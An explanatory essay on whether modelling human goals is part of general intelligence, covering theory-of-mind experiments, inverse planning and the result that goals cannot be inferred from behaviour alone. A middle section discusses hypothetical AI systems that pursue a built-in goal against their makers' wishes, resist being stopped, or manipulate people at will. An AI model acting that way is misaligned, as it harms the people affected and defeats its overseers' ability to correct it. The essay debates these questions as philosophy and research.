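# Is the ability to model human goals a generic part of intelligence?

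## What does it mean to say that modelling human goals is not a generic part of intelligence?

Goal modelling is the ability to represent what another agent wants well enough to predict or explain what it does. People do it constantly and mostly without noticing. For example, a man carrying a pile of books walks up to a closed cupboard, bumps into the door, steps back and bumps into it again. Anyone watching knows at once that he wants to put the books away and can't open the door with his arms full, even though they have only seen him bump into it.

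A watcher who knows the man can infer more about his goals. He may be tidying because guests are due, and if so, he would settle for pushing the books under the bed. He would drop them if he heard his daughter fall down the stairs. An agent's *goal system* is everything it wants, together with its priorities and the links between means and ends. A model of someone's goals can be shallow (he wants the door open) or cover much of that system. Goal modelling is one part of *theory of mind*, the broader ability to attribute goals, beliefs, knowledge and feelings to others.

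On one view, modelling human goals is a special competence that humans have because they descend from a long line of social animals that fared worse when they misread their neighbours. A mind with a different history could then be highly intelligent, and act effectively, without it. The rival view is that a mind able to design aircraft will work out what people want the same way it works out anything else. Neither view is precise enough to test yet, because "intelligence" has at least two meanings relevant here and "not a generic part" has at least four.

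### Where "theory of mind" came from

The Open University's *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions* traces the term "theory of mind" to a study of whether chimpanzees understand what humans are trying to do. In that study, the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

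The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had taken part in laboratory tests for a decade. The researchers showed her half-minute films of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were too high, outside the bars, or behind a box. In one film, the box had heavy cement blocks on it. The trainer paused each film near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the film with the cement blocks. Other films showed a man locked in a cage or shivering beside a heater that had gone out. Sarah matched the first with a key and the second with a burning wick.

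She wasn't just matching shapes, because a key looks nothing like a man rattling a door. Premack and Woodruff took more seriously the possibility that she was completing familiar sequences, or that she put herself in the man's place and chose what she would have done. They called this last account "a theory of mind restricted to purpose", since it credits her with understanding what the man wants but not what he knows. This is roughly goal modelling without the rest of theory of mind. They also guessed that an understanding of motives comes before an understanding of knowledge, across species and as children grow up. If they were right, findings about how well a creature attributes beliefs don't automatically apply to how well it attributes goals.

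They learned little from their own attempt to test whether Sarah attributes knowledge to others. She predicted success for a four-year-old girl as often as for a grown woman, but children of about that age turned out to be able to do all six tasks. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, concluded that twenty years of such research had made no substantial progress towards showing that apes have concepts like "want" and "know".

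Psychologists' standard test of whether children can model beliefs is the *false-belief task*, which checks whether a child can predict the action of a person who believes something untrue. In its best-known form, a child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because, if the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where it was, without considering what Sally believes.

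The task measures rather little of goal modelling, because everybody takes Sally's goal for granted. It also depends on other abilities. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, summarise a study by de Villiers and de Villiers, who tested 258 children aged three to five on three occasions. By the third, the main immediate contributor to success was the child's comprehension of sentences with one clause inside another, such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". A wrong answer may therefore be due as much to difficulty with grammar as to difficulty understanding minds.

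### Two meanings of "intelligence"

People's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Those who do well at reasoning, for example, tend to do well at vocabulary and at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists extract a common factor from these correlations and call it *general intelligence*, or *g*. It is a statistical summary of how people differ, and researchers still dispute what causes it.

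The other meaning has nothing to do with comparing people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit machines and animals as well. They collected definitions by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

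Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment from the set $E$ of all computable environments with a cap on total reward, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue collects a lot of reward in one environment and almost none in the others, so it ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. The agent's internal workings don't affect its score. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, require no particular capacity, and would count even an impossibly large look-up table as intelligent if it performed well enough.

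Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, lists IQ testing and reward maximisation among six rival definitions and observes that none has won wide agreement. Chen hopes to settle on a single definition, but borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over "probability". Carnap thought people were using the word for both the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that they would argue in circles until each said which they meant. For goal modelling, at least, it seems best to follow Carnap and separate intelligence as measured by IQ tests from intelligence as reward maximisation.

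If intelligence means *g*, the question is whether people who score higher on mental tests also understand others better. This concerns differences among people who nearly all have the skill. If every adult modelled goals equally well, there would be no correlation, even if they all did it by general reasoning. And a strong correlation could come from two separate mechanisms that are both impaired by a bad night's sleep or poor schooling.

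On the Legg-Hutter meaning, the question is whether a system that achieves many goals in many environments has to represent what people want. Human test scores are hardly relevant to this, and the Legg-Hutter formula is only slightly relevant. The formula counts other agents as part of the environment and gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. An environment with people in it presumably takes a very long program, so it adds almost nothing to the total score. An agent could therefore score fairly well and still handle every encounter with people badly, but it could not get the highest possible score that way. That score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Legg and Hutter cite proofs that AIXI converges on optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can. It would learn to predict people as well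 as its goals required, without any component designed for that purpose. But no computer can run AIXI, so the question remains open for finite minds with limited data.

### Four readings of the claim

"Modelling human goals is not a generic part of intelligence" can mean any of these:

- (a) Evolution selected for the skill in humans.
- (b) The skill runs on mechanisms of its own.
- (c) The skill needs information or built-in assumptions that general reasoning does not supply.
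- (d) An agent can act effectively without the skill.

Reading (a) is about evolutionary history. Premack and Woodruff thought that people learn to attribute mental states much as they learn to walk and speak, without the lessons they need for reading and arithmetic. We would expect this if natural selection had favoured the skill itself, but selection for something broader, such as quick learning, might produce the same pattern.

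Reading (b) is about the mental mechanisms people have now. Psychologists call a mechanism *domain-specific* if it works on one kind of problem, such as understanding other minds, rather than on problems in general. Dowker and Frye report that researchers still disagree about whether theory of mind is a module of this type or depends on language and executive function (the control of attention and impulses), and even about whether it is a single thing. In a study by Liu that they describe, autistic adolescents did worse than others at inferring intentions from photographs of social scenes but no worse at inferring physical causes, as reading (b) predicts. Even this evidence is not clear-cut, because the autistic participants' scores on intentions correlated with their ability to divide attention, which is not a specifically social ability.

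Reading (c) concerns what an inference about goals has to start from. Part of this may be information. LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that people can understand one another's intent precisely because they share a language, which lets them spell out what they want in any degree of detail. "Precisely because" looks too strong, since people can tell what the man at the cupboard wants even though he hasn't said a word. But it is hard to deny that talk conveys far more about what people want than gaze and gesture do, and a clever mind that had never heard any talk would be short of data. The other part may be assumptions. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that behaviour alone never settles what someone wants. People may fill the gap by using their own minds as a template.

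Reading (d) concerns agents of any sort, not just human beings. *Effective action* here means achieving one's own goals in a given environment, by whatever means. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever its owner specifies. The owner has a button to press in case of regret, and the pump is set to make it almost impossible that anyone will ever press it. When a wish goes wrong, the owner reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls from the sky before they can press it. This outcome meets the specification, and the pump produces it without understanding what its owner wants. Because the pump is magic, the example shows only that reading (d) makes sense. Deep Blue is a real example, but a weak one, because playing chess doesn't require knowing what people want out of life.

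None of the four entails another. Sight, for example, evolved, has its own organs, and delivers information that no amount of reasoning could replace, but a hawk can't do without it. So (a), (b) and (c) could all be true of goal modelling while (d) is false. Only (d) is true of extracting square roots by hand. Anyone who reasons well enough can derive the method, our ancestors didn't evolve to do it, and plenty of people live effectively without it.

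The remaining combinations are also possible. Selection for understanding one's neighbours might have worked by enlarging a general capacity to learn, in which case (a) would be true without (b) or (c). Reading is an example of (b) without (a), because practised readers recognise words with a patch of cortex tuned to print, although writing is far too recent for a reading organ to have evolved. A graphics chip is an example of (b) without (c), because a computer's main processor could do the same work more slowly. The street plan of Lisbon is an example of (c) without (a) or (b), because nobody can deduce it but any general learner can pick it up from a map.

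The distinction matters because these readings are easy to confuse. The argument "Humans evolved to understand each other, so a machine that didn't evolve that way won't" starts from (a) and ends close to (d), but it needs several further premises to get there.

### Understanding a goal and sharing it

All four readings are about understanding what someone wants, which is separate from caring whether they get it. A swindler, for example, needs an excellent model of what the victim hopes for, but doesn't care whether the victim gets it.

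Sarah may offer a milder case. Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems again with two actors, her favourite trainer, Keith, and a man they call Bill, for whom she showed no affection. This time the photographs included failures, such as the actor falling over the box. Sarah chose the solution eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill. In a follow-up with Bill alone, she chose a failure in ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten failures matched the problem he was facing. Choosing the failure that matches Bill's problem takes as much understanding of what he is trying to do as choosing the solution. The evidence comes from one animal and a few trials, and Premack and Woodruff add that she might not have wished him the same harm in person.

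People who argue about dangerous AI have debated this distinction at length. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that a family of scenarios is incoherent. In these scenarios, an extremely capable AI, told to make humans happy, wires everyone up to a supply of dopamine or keeps them blissful in jars. The AI is supposed to be too clever for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence might mean doing something violently against people's will. Loosemore argues that any intelligent system would know its own reasoning can go wrong, and would take its makers' protests as a sign that it had. To carry on regardless, it would need what he calls a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which contradicts what it knows about itself.

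The usual reply to Loosemore is that the AI may know exactly what its makers meant by "happy", and know that they would be appalled, but what it pursues still depends on the goal they actually built in. Knowing that they would have preferred another goal gives it no reason to switch. Similarly, people know why sexual desire evolved through natural selection, yet they use contraception without any sense of contradiction. The makers also can't leave the finished system to work out what they meant, because they have to give it a goal before it is clever enough to do so.

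The reply seems logically right, since "They meant one thing" and "I am pursuing another" are compatible. Loosemore's charge does apply to a narrower case, a system whose goal is to do what its makers meant but which misjudges what they meant despite everything it knows. Such a system would have failed at understanding, and one that failed like that in every area would not be much of a threat. He also proposes that an AI could choose its plans by satisfying thousands of weak constraints at once, with the same mechanisms handling its motives and its thinking. In a mind built that way, understanding and caring might be harder to separate in practice, even though they remain different things.

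Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Loosemore rejects the Legg-Hutter definition as a sleight of hand that lets a single-minded optimiser count as intelligent, and wants to start from what seven billion human beings already do. But neither side defends reading (d) for an AI acting freely among people. An AI that nobody could stop would have to anticipate how people would try to stop it, so it would need a fair idea of what they wanted.

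## Why can't goals simply be read off behaviour?

Observers can see what people do but not what they want, so they have to infer goals from behaviour. According to reading (c), this inference requires something that general reasoning does not supply. Psychologists have a precise account of how the inference might work, which makes it fairly easy to see what that extra requirement is.

### Running a planner backwards

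A woman walks past a bakery and goes into a café. Most people would say she wanted coffee, because if she had wanted bread she would have stopped at the bakery. This inference is an example of *inverse planning*, which means inferring goals by asking which of them would have made the observed behaviour likely. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned it into a calculation.

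The calculation starts from a list of goals that the woman might have, each with a prior probability (how likely it was before anyone saw her walk). It also needs a *planner*, the process, rational or flawed, that turns an agent's goals into behaviour. Baker and colleagues assume a planner that makes an action more likely the better it serves the goal, but doesn't pick the best action every time. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

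$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

For the planner they use a formula called softmax:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta U_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U_g(a')}}$$

Here $U_g(a)$ is how well action $a$ turns out for someone with goal $g$, and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. If $\beta$ is large, she almost always does, and if it is zero, she chooses at random.

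Suppose that the shop she wants is worth 10 to her, the other shop is worth 0, each block she has to walk subtracts 1 from a shop's value, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If she wants coffee, the café has a value of 10 − 5 = 5 and the bakery has a value of 0 − 2 = −2, so softmax gives a probability of 0.80 that she goes to the café. If she wants bread, the café has a value of −5 and the bakery has a value of 8, so that probability is 0.07. With equal priors, the probability that she wanted coffee is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.07), or about 0.92.

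The formula also allows $\beta$ to be negative, which would describe a woman who systematically chooses the worse option. If she wants bread, she is very likely to walk past the bakery.

| Assumed planner | Chance of this walk if she wants coffee | Chance of this walk if she wants bread | Probability that she wanted coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses fairly well ($\beta$ = 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
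| Chooses at random ($\beta$ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chooses systematically badly ($\beta$ = −0.2) | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

The walk is the same in all three rows. Depending on what the observer assumes about how she makes decisions, it is good evidence that she wants coffee, no evidence of what she wants, or fairly good evidence that she wants bread.

People seem to reason roughly as the first row describes. In one experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three possible destinations. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. With one fixed goal for the dot, inverse planning's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.82. The correlation rose to 0.97 when the goal could occasionally change.

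These figures look less impressive beside a crude rule that Baker and colleagues also tested: the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards. The rule involves hardly any planning, yet it scored 0.96. The two approaches agree on most trials, so the evidence for inverse planning comes from the few where they differ. In some of those, the dot walks all the way round a wall that has a gap in it, and its next few steps would suit A and B equally well. The crude rule rates A and B about equally likely, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Making that inference requires considering what the dot would have done if it had had a different goal.

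Baker and colleagues also helped the participants by telling them that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, that they couldn't pass through walls, and that each was heading for a goal. This gave the participants the planner and the list of goals in advance. Baker and colleagues say that inferring goals from behaviour is an ill-posed problem, like working out a three-dimensional scene from a flat image, and that solving it requires strong prior knowledge of what minds are like.

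Much of what people do makes sense only to someone who knows what bodies can do. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, give the example of a child who holds several toy blocks between her chin and her right hand while her left hand fits another into place. Their model, GenEA, plans with jointed limbs, imprecise movements and simulated gravity, and it treats plans that take less kinetic energy as more likely. For example, it rates pulling out one block as a particularly good plan if that lets the others drop into their final positions. Sixty people judged what a builder was trying to make and what the builder would do next, and the model's answers closely matched theirs. It did better than the same model without the physics, and better than ChatGPT 5.0, which OpenAI has since superseded. The knowledge that GenEA adds isn't social,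 since anyone who stacks blocks needs it, even if they never wonder what somebody else is building.

Economists also infer preferences from choices, under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economics and machine learning developed separately for this, and find that the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the softmax. The largest application they know of fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes it then recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better by the project's own measure. Both fields assume that people choose more or less rationally, and both face the problem that many different sets of preferences fit the same choices.

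### The same walk with everything reversed

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem becomes insoluble, even with unlimited data, if the observer doesn't assume rationality and tries to infer the planner along with the goals.

They write a person's goals as a reward function $R$, which gives a score to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ takes the reward function and returns a policy $\pi$, which lists what the person does in every situation, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any planner there is a reversed planner, written $-p$, which does with a reward whatever the original would have done with its negative. Give the reversed planner a negated reward, and the two minus signs cancel:

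$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

In the café example, the reversed pair describes a woman who hates coffee as much as the first woman likes it, enjoys every block of the walk, and usually picks the option that suits her least. For her, the café is worth −10 + 5 = −5 and the bakery is worth 2. With $\beta$ at −0.2, the probability that she goes to the café is 0.80, the same as before.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. An observer who starts out thinking the two descriptions equally likely will still think so after a year, because both give the same probability to everything she does. Asking her doesn't help either, since her answers are also behaviour. A woman who hated coffee and always acted against her own interests would say "I love coffee" whenever the ordinary woman would. Language lets people spell out what they want, as LaCroix points out, but only to listeners who already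 assume that speakers mostly mean what they say.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is worse than the ambiguity Rawat and Rust describe, because it remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Some of the ambiguity Rawat and Rust describe is harmless, since doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change her preferences. Most of the rest would disappear if the observer could watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any reward function and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward altogether. If a machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function on which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

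The same behaviour can fit opposite goals even if we assume that nobody reliably does the opposite of what serves them. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as though he has that pair. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and believe, based on his manner, that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational in both cases because her belief about Bob's cards differs too.

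Beliefs are therefore a third unknown, alongside goals and the planner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues similarly that artificial agents' behaviour only partly reveals their beliefs about the world, so an observer can't be sure what they will do when circumstances change. Someone could settle Alice's case by looking at how she reached her decision, since reasoning from the cards differs from reasoning from Bob's manner. But they would first have to know which of her brain states were about the cards and which were about Bob.

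In real life, her friends would wait and see what she does on other nights. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but say it works because her friends already assume a great deal about her.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

A natural objection is that the reversed woman is an absurdly complicated hypothesis. Scientists always have infinitely many theories that fit their data, and they choose between them using Occam's razor, the rule that prefers the simpler theory. Why can't we use the same rule to infer goals from behaviour?

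Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, the same measure $K$ that Legg and Hutter use to weight environments. By this measure the reversed pair is hardly more complicated than the original, because all it takes is the original program plus an instruction to flip two signs. And there are some very simple pairs that no sane person would propose:

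- The woman wants nothing whatsoever, and her planner just makes her do what she does.
- She wants, at every moment, to do precisely what she is doing, and always succeeds.
- She hates everything she does, and her planner always picks what she hates most.

All of these predict her behaviour perfectly. To see why they are so simple, take any pair at all that fits her behaviour, including the sensible one. Running its planner on its reward produces her policy, so a program for the pair is already, with a line or two added, a program for the policy. And a program for the policy becomes a program for the woman who wants nothing as soon as someone adds "and her reward is always zero". Writing $p_\pi$ for the planner that outputs $\pi$ regardless, and ignoring a few extra bits at each step:

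$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\lesssim\; K(\pi) \;\lesssim\; K(p, R)$$

So the absurd pair is about as short as a pair can be. The sensible pair has to be at least that long, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is much longer, because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account of those people has to specify how much of each offer came from liking chocolate and how much from the digits, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd account, that they want nothing and this is just what they do, needs none of that. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair, but the part about reversed signs doesn't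 depend on it.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which leaves a loophole. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had a one-character name, and Occam's razor would then favour that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, and for their purposes they are right to, because the designer would have put the answer in by hand. But the loophole may matter more for human psychology, because a brain that finds "she wanted coffee" the obvious explanation could be using something like that language.

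### What people bring to the task

Many people think the result must be wrong because it rules out something they do every day. They work out what a friend wants by watching her, she confirms they are right, and they go on to predict what she does next.

Armstrong argues that people infer goals from behaviour using assumptions they don't notice they are making. He describes humans as having an empathy module, which estimates what another person wants, and a prediction module, which uses that estimate to forecast what the person will do. There was little evolutionary pressure for these modules to differ much between people, so two people who watch a third will reach similar conclusions about what she wants. She will too when she applies her own empathy module to herself, with the advantage of knowing her own deliberations. Because the two modules evolved together, the forecasts are usually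 correct. The observers agree because their modules are similar, and her behaviour alone doesn't determine their conclusions.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong adds that an explanation can seem simple just because it comes easily to us. People found it easy to explain lightning by saying "Thor is angry" because they already had the mental machinery for thinking about anger. Written out for something without that machinery, the explanation would be far longer than the equations of electromagnetism. He thinks "she wanted coffee" seems simple for the same reason.

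He also says that the modules work well only in typical situations. They evolved for dealing with ordinary humans, and he expects them to fail on people who have rewritten their own minds, on artificial minds, and on mergers of the two. The modules already vary somewhat between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

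The mathematics supports only part of this account, namely that observers who agree must share some assumptions. Armstrong guesses that people share them because these assumptions are built into two evolved modules, but the theorem would also hold if people had learned them. Whether people understand others by using their own minds as a model is a separate, empirical question.

Some of Armstrong's readers thought that he had proved too much. One compared a person's values to the files on a computer. A physicist who simulated every particle in the computer could predict what it did without mentioning files, and could "prove", by Armstrong's method, that it had none. But this would show only that the physicist hadn't yet defined "file". Defining files as what appears when you click on the file viewer would be imperfect but usable. A person's values could similarly be defined as whatever her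 actions serve better than most of the other actions open to her would. People talk about values because it lets them make rough predictions with little effort.

The definition rules out the reversed woman, because her actions serve her values worse than the alternatives would, and it rules out the woman who wants nothing. It doesn't rule out the woman who wants to do precisely what she is doing, because her actions serve that goal perfectly. To exclude her, the definition would need to add something like "goals are mostly about outcomes, such as having coffee, and tend to last from one day to the next". That is a sensible addition, but Armstrong would say that it is an assumption, and that he never denied that people could use it to infer goals from behaviour. He has said that disputes of this sort are mostly about emphasis, and he seems to be right.

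Predictive success, however, cannot distinguish the reversed pair from the sensible one, because both make the same predictions in every situation. A forecaster may not even need to model goals, just as a chess program can learn to predict a human player's moves without modelling why the player wants to win. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that has seen everything, predicts people perfectly and manipulates them at will, but concludes that they are fully rational. In his view, that conclusion would not be wrong. It would cause problems only if the AI tried to give people what they want, because it would treat every mistake and every failure of willpower as a preference.

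One commenter, Veedrac, objects to the idea that preferences are merely an interpretation. Veedrac says people really do like some things better than others, just as heat is real even though a thermometer can use any scale, including one that gives hotter things lower numbers. Armstrong replies that an observer with no human machinery wouldn't describe people as having any particular preferences. Veedrac's position seems more natural, at least for feelings as plain as pain. Reading (c) doesn't depend on who is right, because even if liking is a real state of the brain, an observer who sees only behaviour still has to know which behaviour goes with it.

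A few words are enough to rule out the reversed woman, but separating what people want from the mistakes they make takes far more. A man who smokes may enjoy it, may want to stop and keep failing, or may wrongly believe that it is harmless. The assumption that his actions mostly serve his goals is compatible with all three.

### Working from one value to another

Even an observer who had solved all this would know only about the goals people had acted on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. He would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have one either.

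His explanation is that values have reasons behind them. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. An observer who knows that she wants to avoid flu, and that she believes the vaccine works, can predict that she will want it. An observer who sees her having the injection can reason the other way. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

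$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Suppose catching flu has a value of −100 for Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. If she is indifferent to injections themselves, being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. A list of her preferences with a number beside each would include the 15 but not the reason for it. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is why researchers who work with such lists have overlooked the connections between preferences. Someone who saw only that she chose the vaccine might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated.

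Human values that seem endlessly varied might follow from a modest number of basic ones, together with beliefs about how the world works. That would make modelling them a much smaller task. Most of those beliefs are ordinary knowledge, such as what scorpions do to people, which a clever mind of any origin could learn.

It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, however. The formula is linear, so if every basic value changes sign, every derived value does too. A Miriam who wanted flu would value the vaccine at −15, but if she also reliably chose what suited her least, she would still get vaccinated. The web of reasons is just as coherent with all the signs reversed. De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim otherwise. He says that his inferences rely on people being instrumentally rational (choosing means that serve their ends), and he extends that assumption from actions to values. He shows that an observer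 who makes this assumption can infer a lot about what people value.

### Where the assumptions could come from

Reading (c) now looks right about the need for assumptions, since behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to establish what someone wants. This doesn't show that the assumptions have to come from evolution.

People can write in assumptions about the planner, the process that turns a person's goals into behaviour. The engineers behind the Google Maps model did this when they assumed that travellers choose more or less sensibly. A rough assumption may be good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies conditions under which small errors about the planner cause only small errors about the goals, and a better model of the planner always gives a better estimate of the goals.

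If either a person's goals or their biases are known, a general learner can often infer the other. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes the goals of simulated drivers as known and recovers the biases in what they pay attention to. *Human irrationality* (2021) instead infers preferences from a known bias, in an example where a hole lies near two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so anyone who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her path.

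*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn goals and biases together. With five kinds of simulated bias, this worked better overall than assuming that people choose perfectly or by softmax. But the learning still needs a starting assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method of this kind as promising, and note that it starts from a roughly rational planner and adjusts from there.

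Children might do something similar. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child could learn how much weight the people around her give to themselves, their relatives, their friends and strangers. The child can't see these weights, only a handful of decisions by a few people. She pools these decisions to estimate general principles, which serve as her prior for interpreting people she has never met. But she already treats what people do as an attempt to get what they value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also suggest that a readiness to give other people's welfare some weight is innate.

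Quillien (2021) offers evidence for the evolutionary account in *A computational framework for social valuation inference*, arguing that natural selection gave people machinery for estimating how much others value them. In his example, a housemate takes your can of soda. This is more annoying if he has two sips and throws the rest away than if he comes home parched and drinks it all. You lose the same soda either way, but in the first case he was willing to deprive you of it for almost no benefit to himself. In Quillien's experiments, people saw some of a partner's choices about how to divide costs and benefits, and predicted the others. Their predictions closely tracked those of an ideal Bayesian observer, which could result from either good evolved machinery or good learning over a lifetime of dealing with other people.

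Armstrong and Mindermann say that the assumptions people share are "not learned from observations". That is true of a learner that sees only behaviour and has no idea what to look for in it. But human behaviour includes a vast amount of talk about what people want, so a learner can observe what people say the woman on her way to the café wants. A general learner could pick up the pattern in such remarks like any other, and end up attributing goals much as people do. It would still have to assume that those remarks are the standard, but that assumption is much shorter than a full theory of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann object to using people's own verdicts because those verdicts are unstable. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and in one study some participants changed their minds about it after hearing an argument. A learner that took its assumptions from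 what people say would be no more consistent than they are.

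## Do people understand others by using their own minds as a model?

The assumptions could come from the observer's own mind. To work out that the woman walking to the café wanted coffee, an observer needs a planner. Every human observer already has one, which they use to decide where to walk themselves. If they can run it on someone else's situation, they don't need to know any principles of human psychology. Predicting another person this way is called *simulation*. Relying on simulation would make the human skill special, because simulation works only if the observer's mind resembles the other person's.

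### Simulating a mind or having a theory of one

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed modern simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon became its most influential defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the theory with a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's pieces and aims, uses her own decision-making to choose a move without playing it, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't consult general facts about how people decide.

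According to the rival view, theory-theory, she does consult such facts, though mostly unconsciously. One such fact is that people who want something, and believe an action will get it, will usually take that action. Supporters of theory-theory disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Some think children build it up as scientists do, by testing hypotheses with a general-purpose learning mechanism. Others think much of it is innate and matures in a mental module dedicated to understanding minds. The innate version fits reading (b), that the skill depends on its own mechanisms. The learned version suggests that any sufficiently good learner could acquire the skill.

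The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation still relies on a theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, the answer depends on what he knows about bridges. He saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person is much more like another person than like a bridge. Someone who runs their own decision-making on another person's beliefs and goals will tend to get the right answer, whether or not they know why the method works. This seems a good reply, but it implies that a mind very different from ours could simulate us only by knowing a lot about us, as Dennett would need to know about bridges to simulate one.

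Simulation is also only part of goal modelling. It predicts behaviour from goals, so an observer who wants to infer a goal needs some idea of which goals to try, and has to test them until one produces what the other person did. This is inverse planning with the observer's own mind as the planner. It would explain why nobody seriously considers the possibility that the woman hates coffee and always acts against her own interests, since few people can simulate choosing that way.

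### What people's mistakes reveal

The two theories predict different mistakes. People who simulate someone else's mind have to keep their own beliefs and preferences out of the simulation, which takes effort, so they should often attribute their own state of mind to the other person. People do make this mistake. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which adults learned that Vicki had left her violin in a blue container and that someone had moved it while she was away. Some were told that the violin was now in the red container, and others only that it was in a different one. Those told about the red container thought Vicki was less likely to look in the blue one first, although what they knew could not affect where she would look.

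This "curse of knowledge" is weaker in adults than it first appeared. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven experiments with large samples and found an effect in the same direction as the original but less than half the size. They doubt that it matters much in everyday life.

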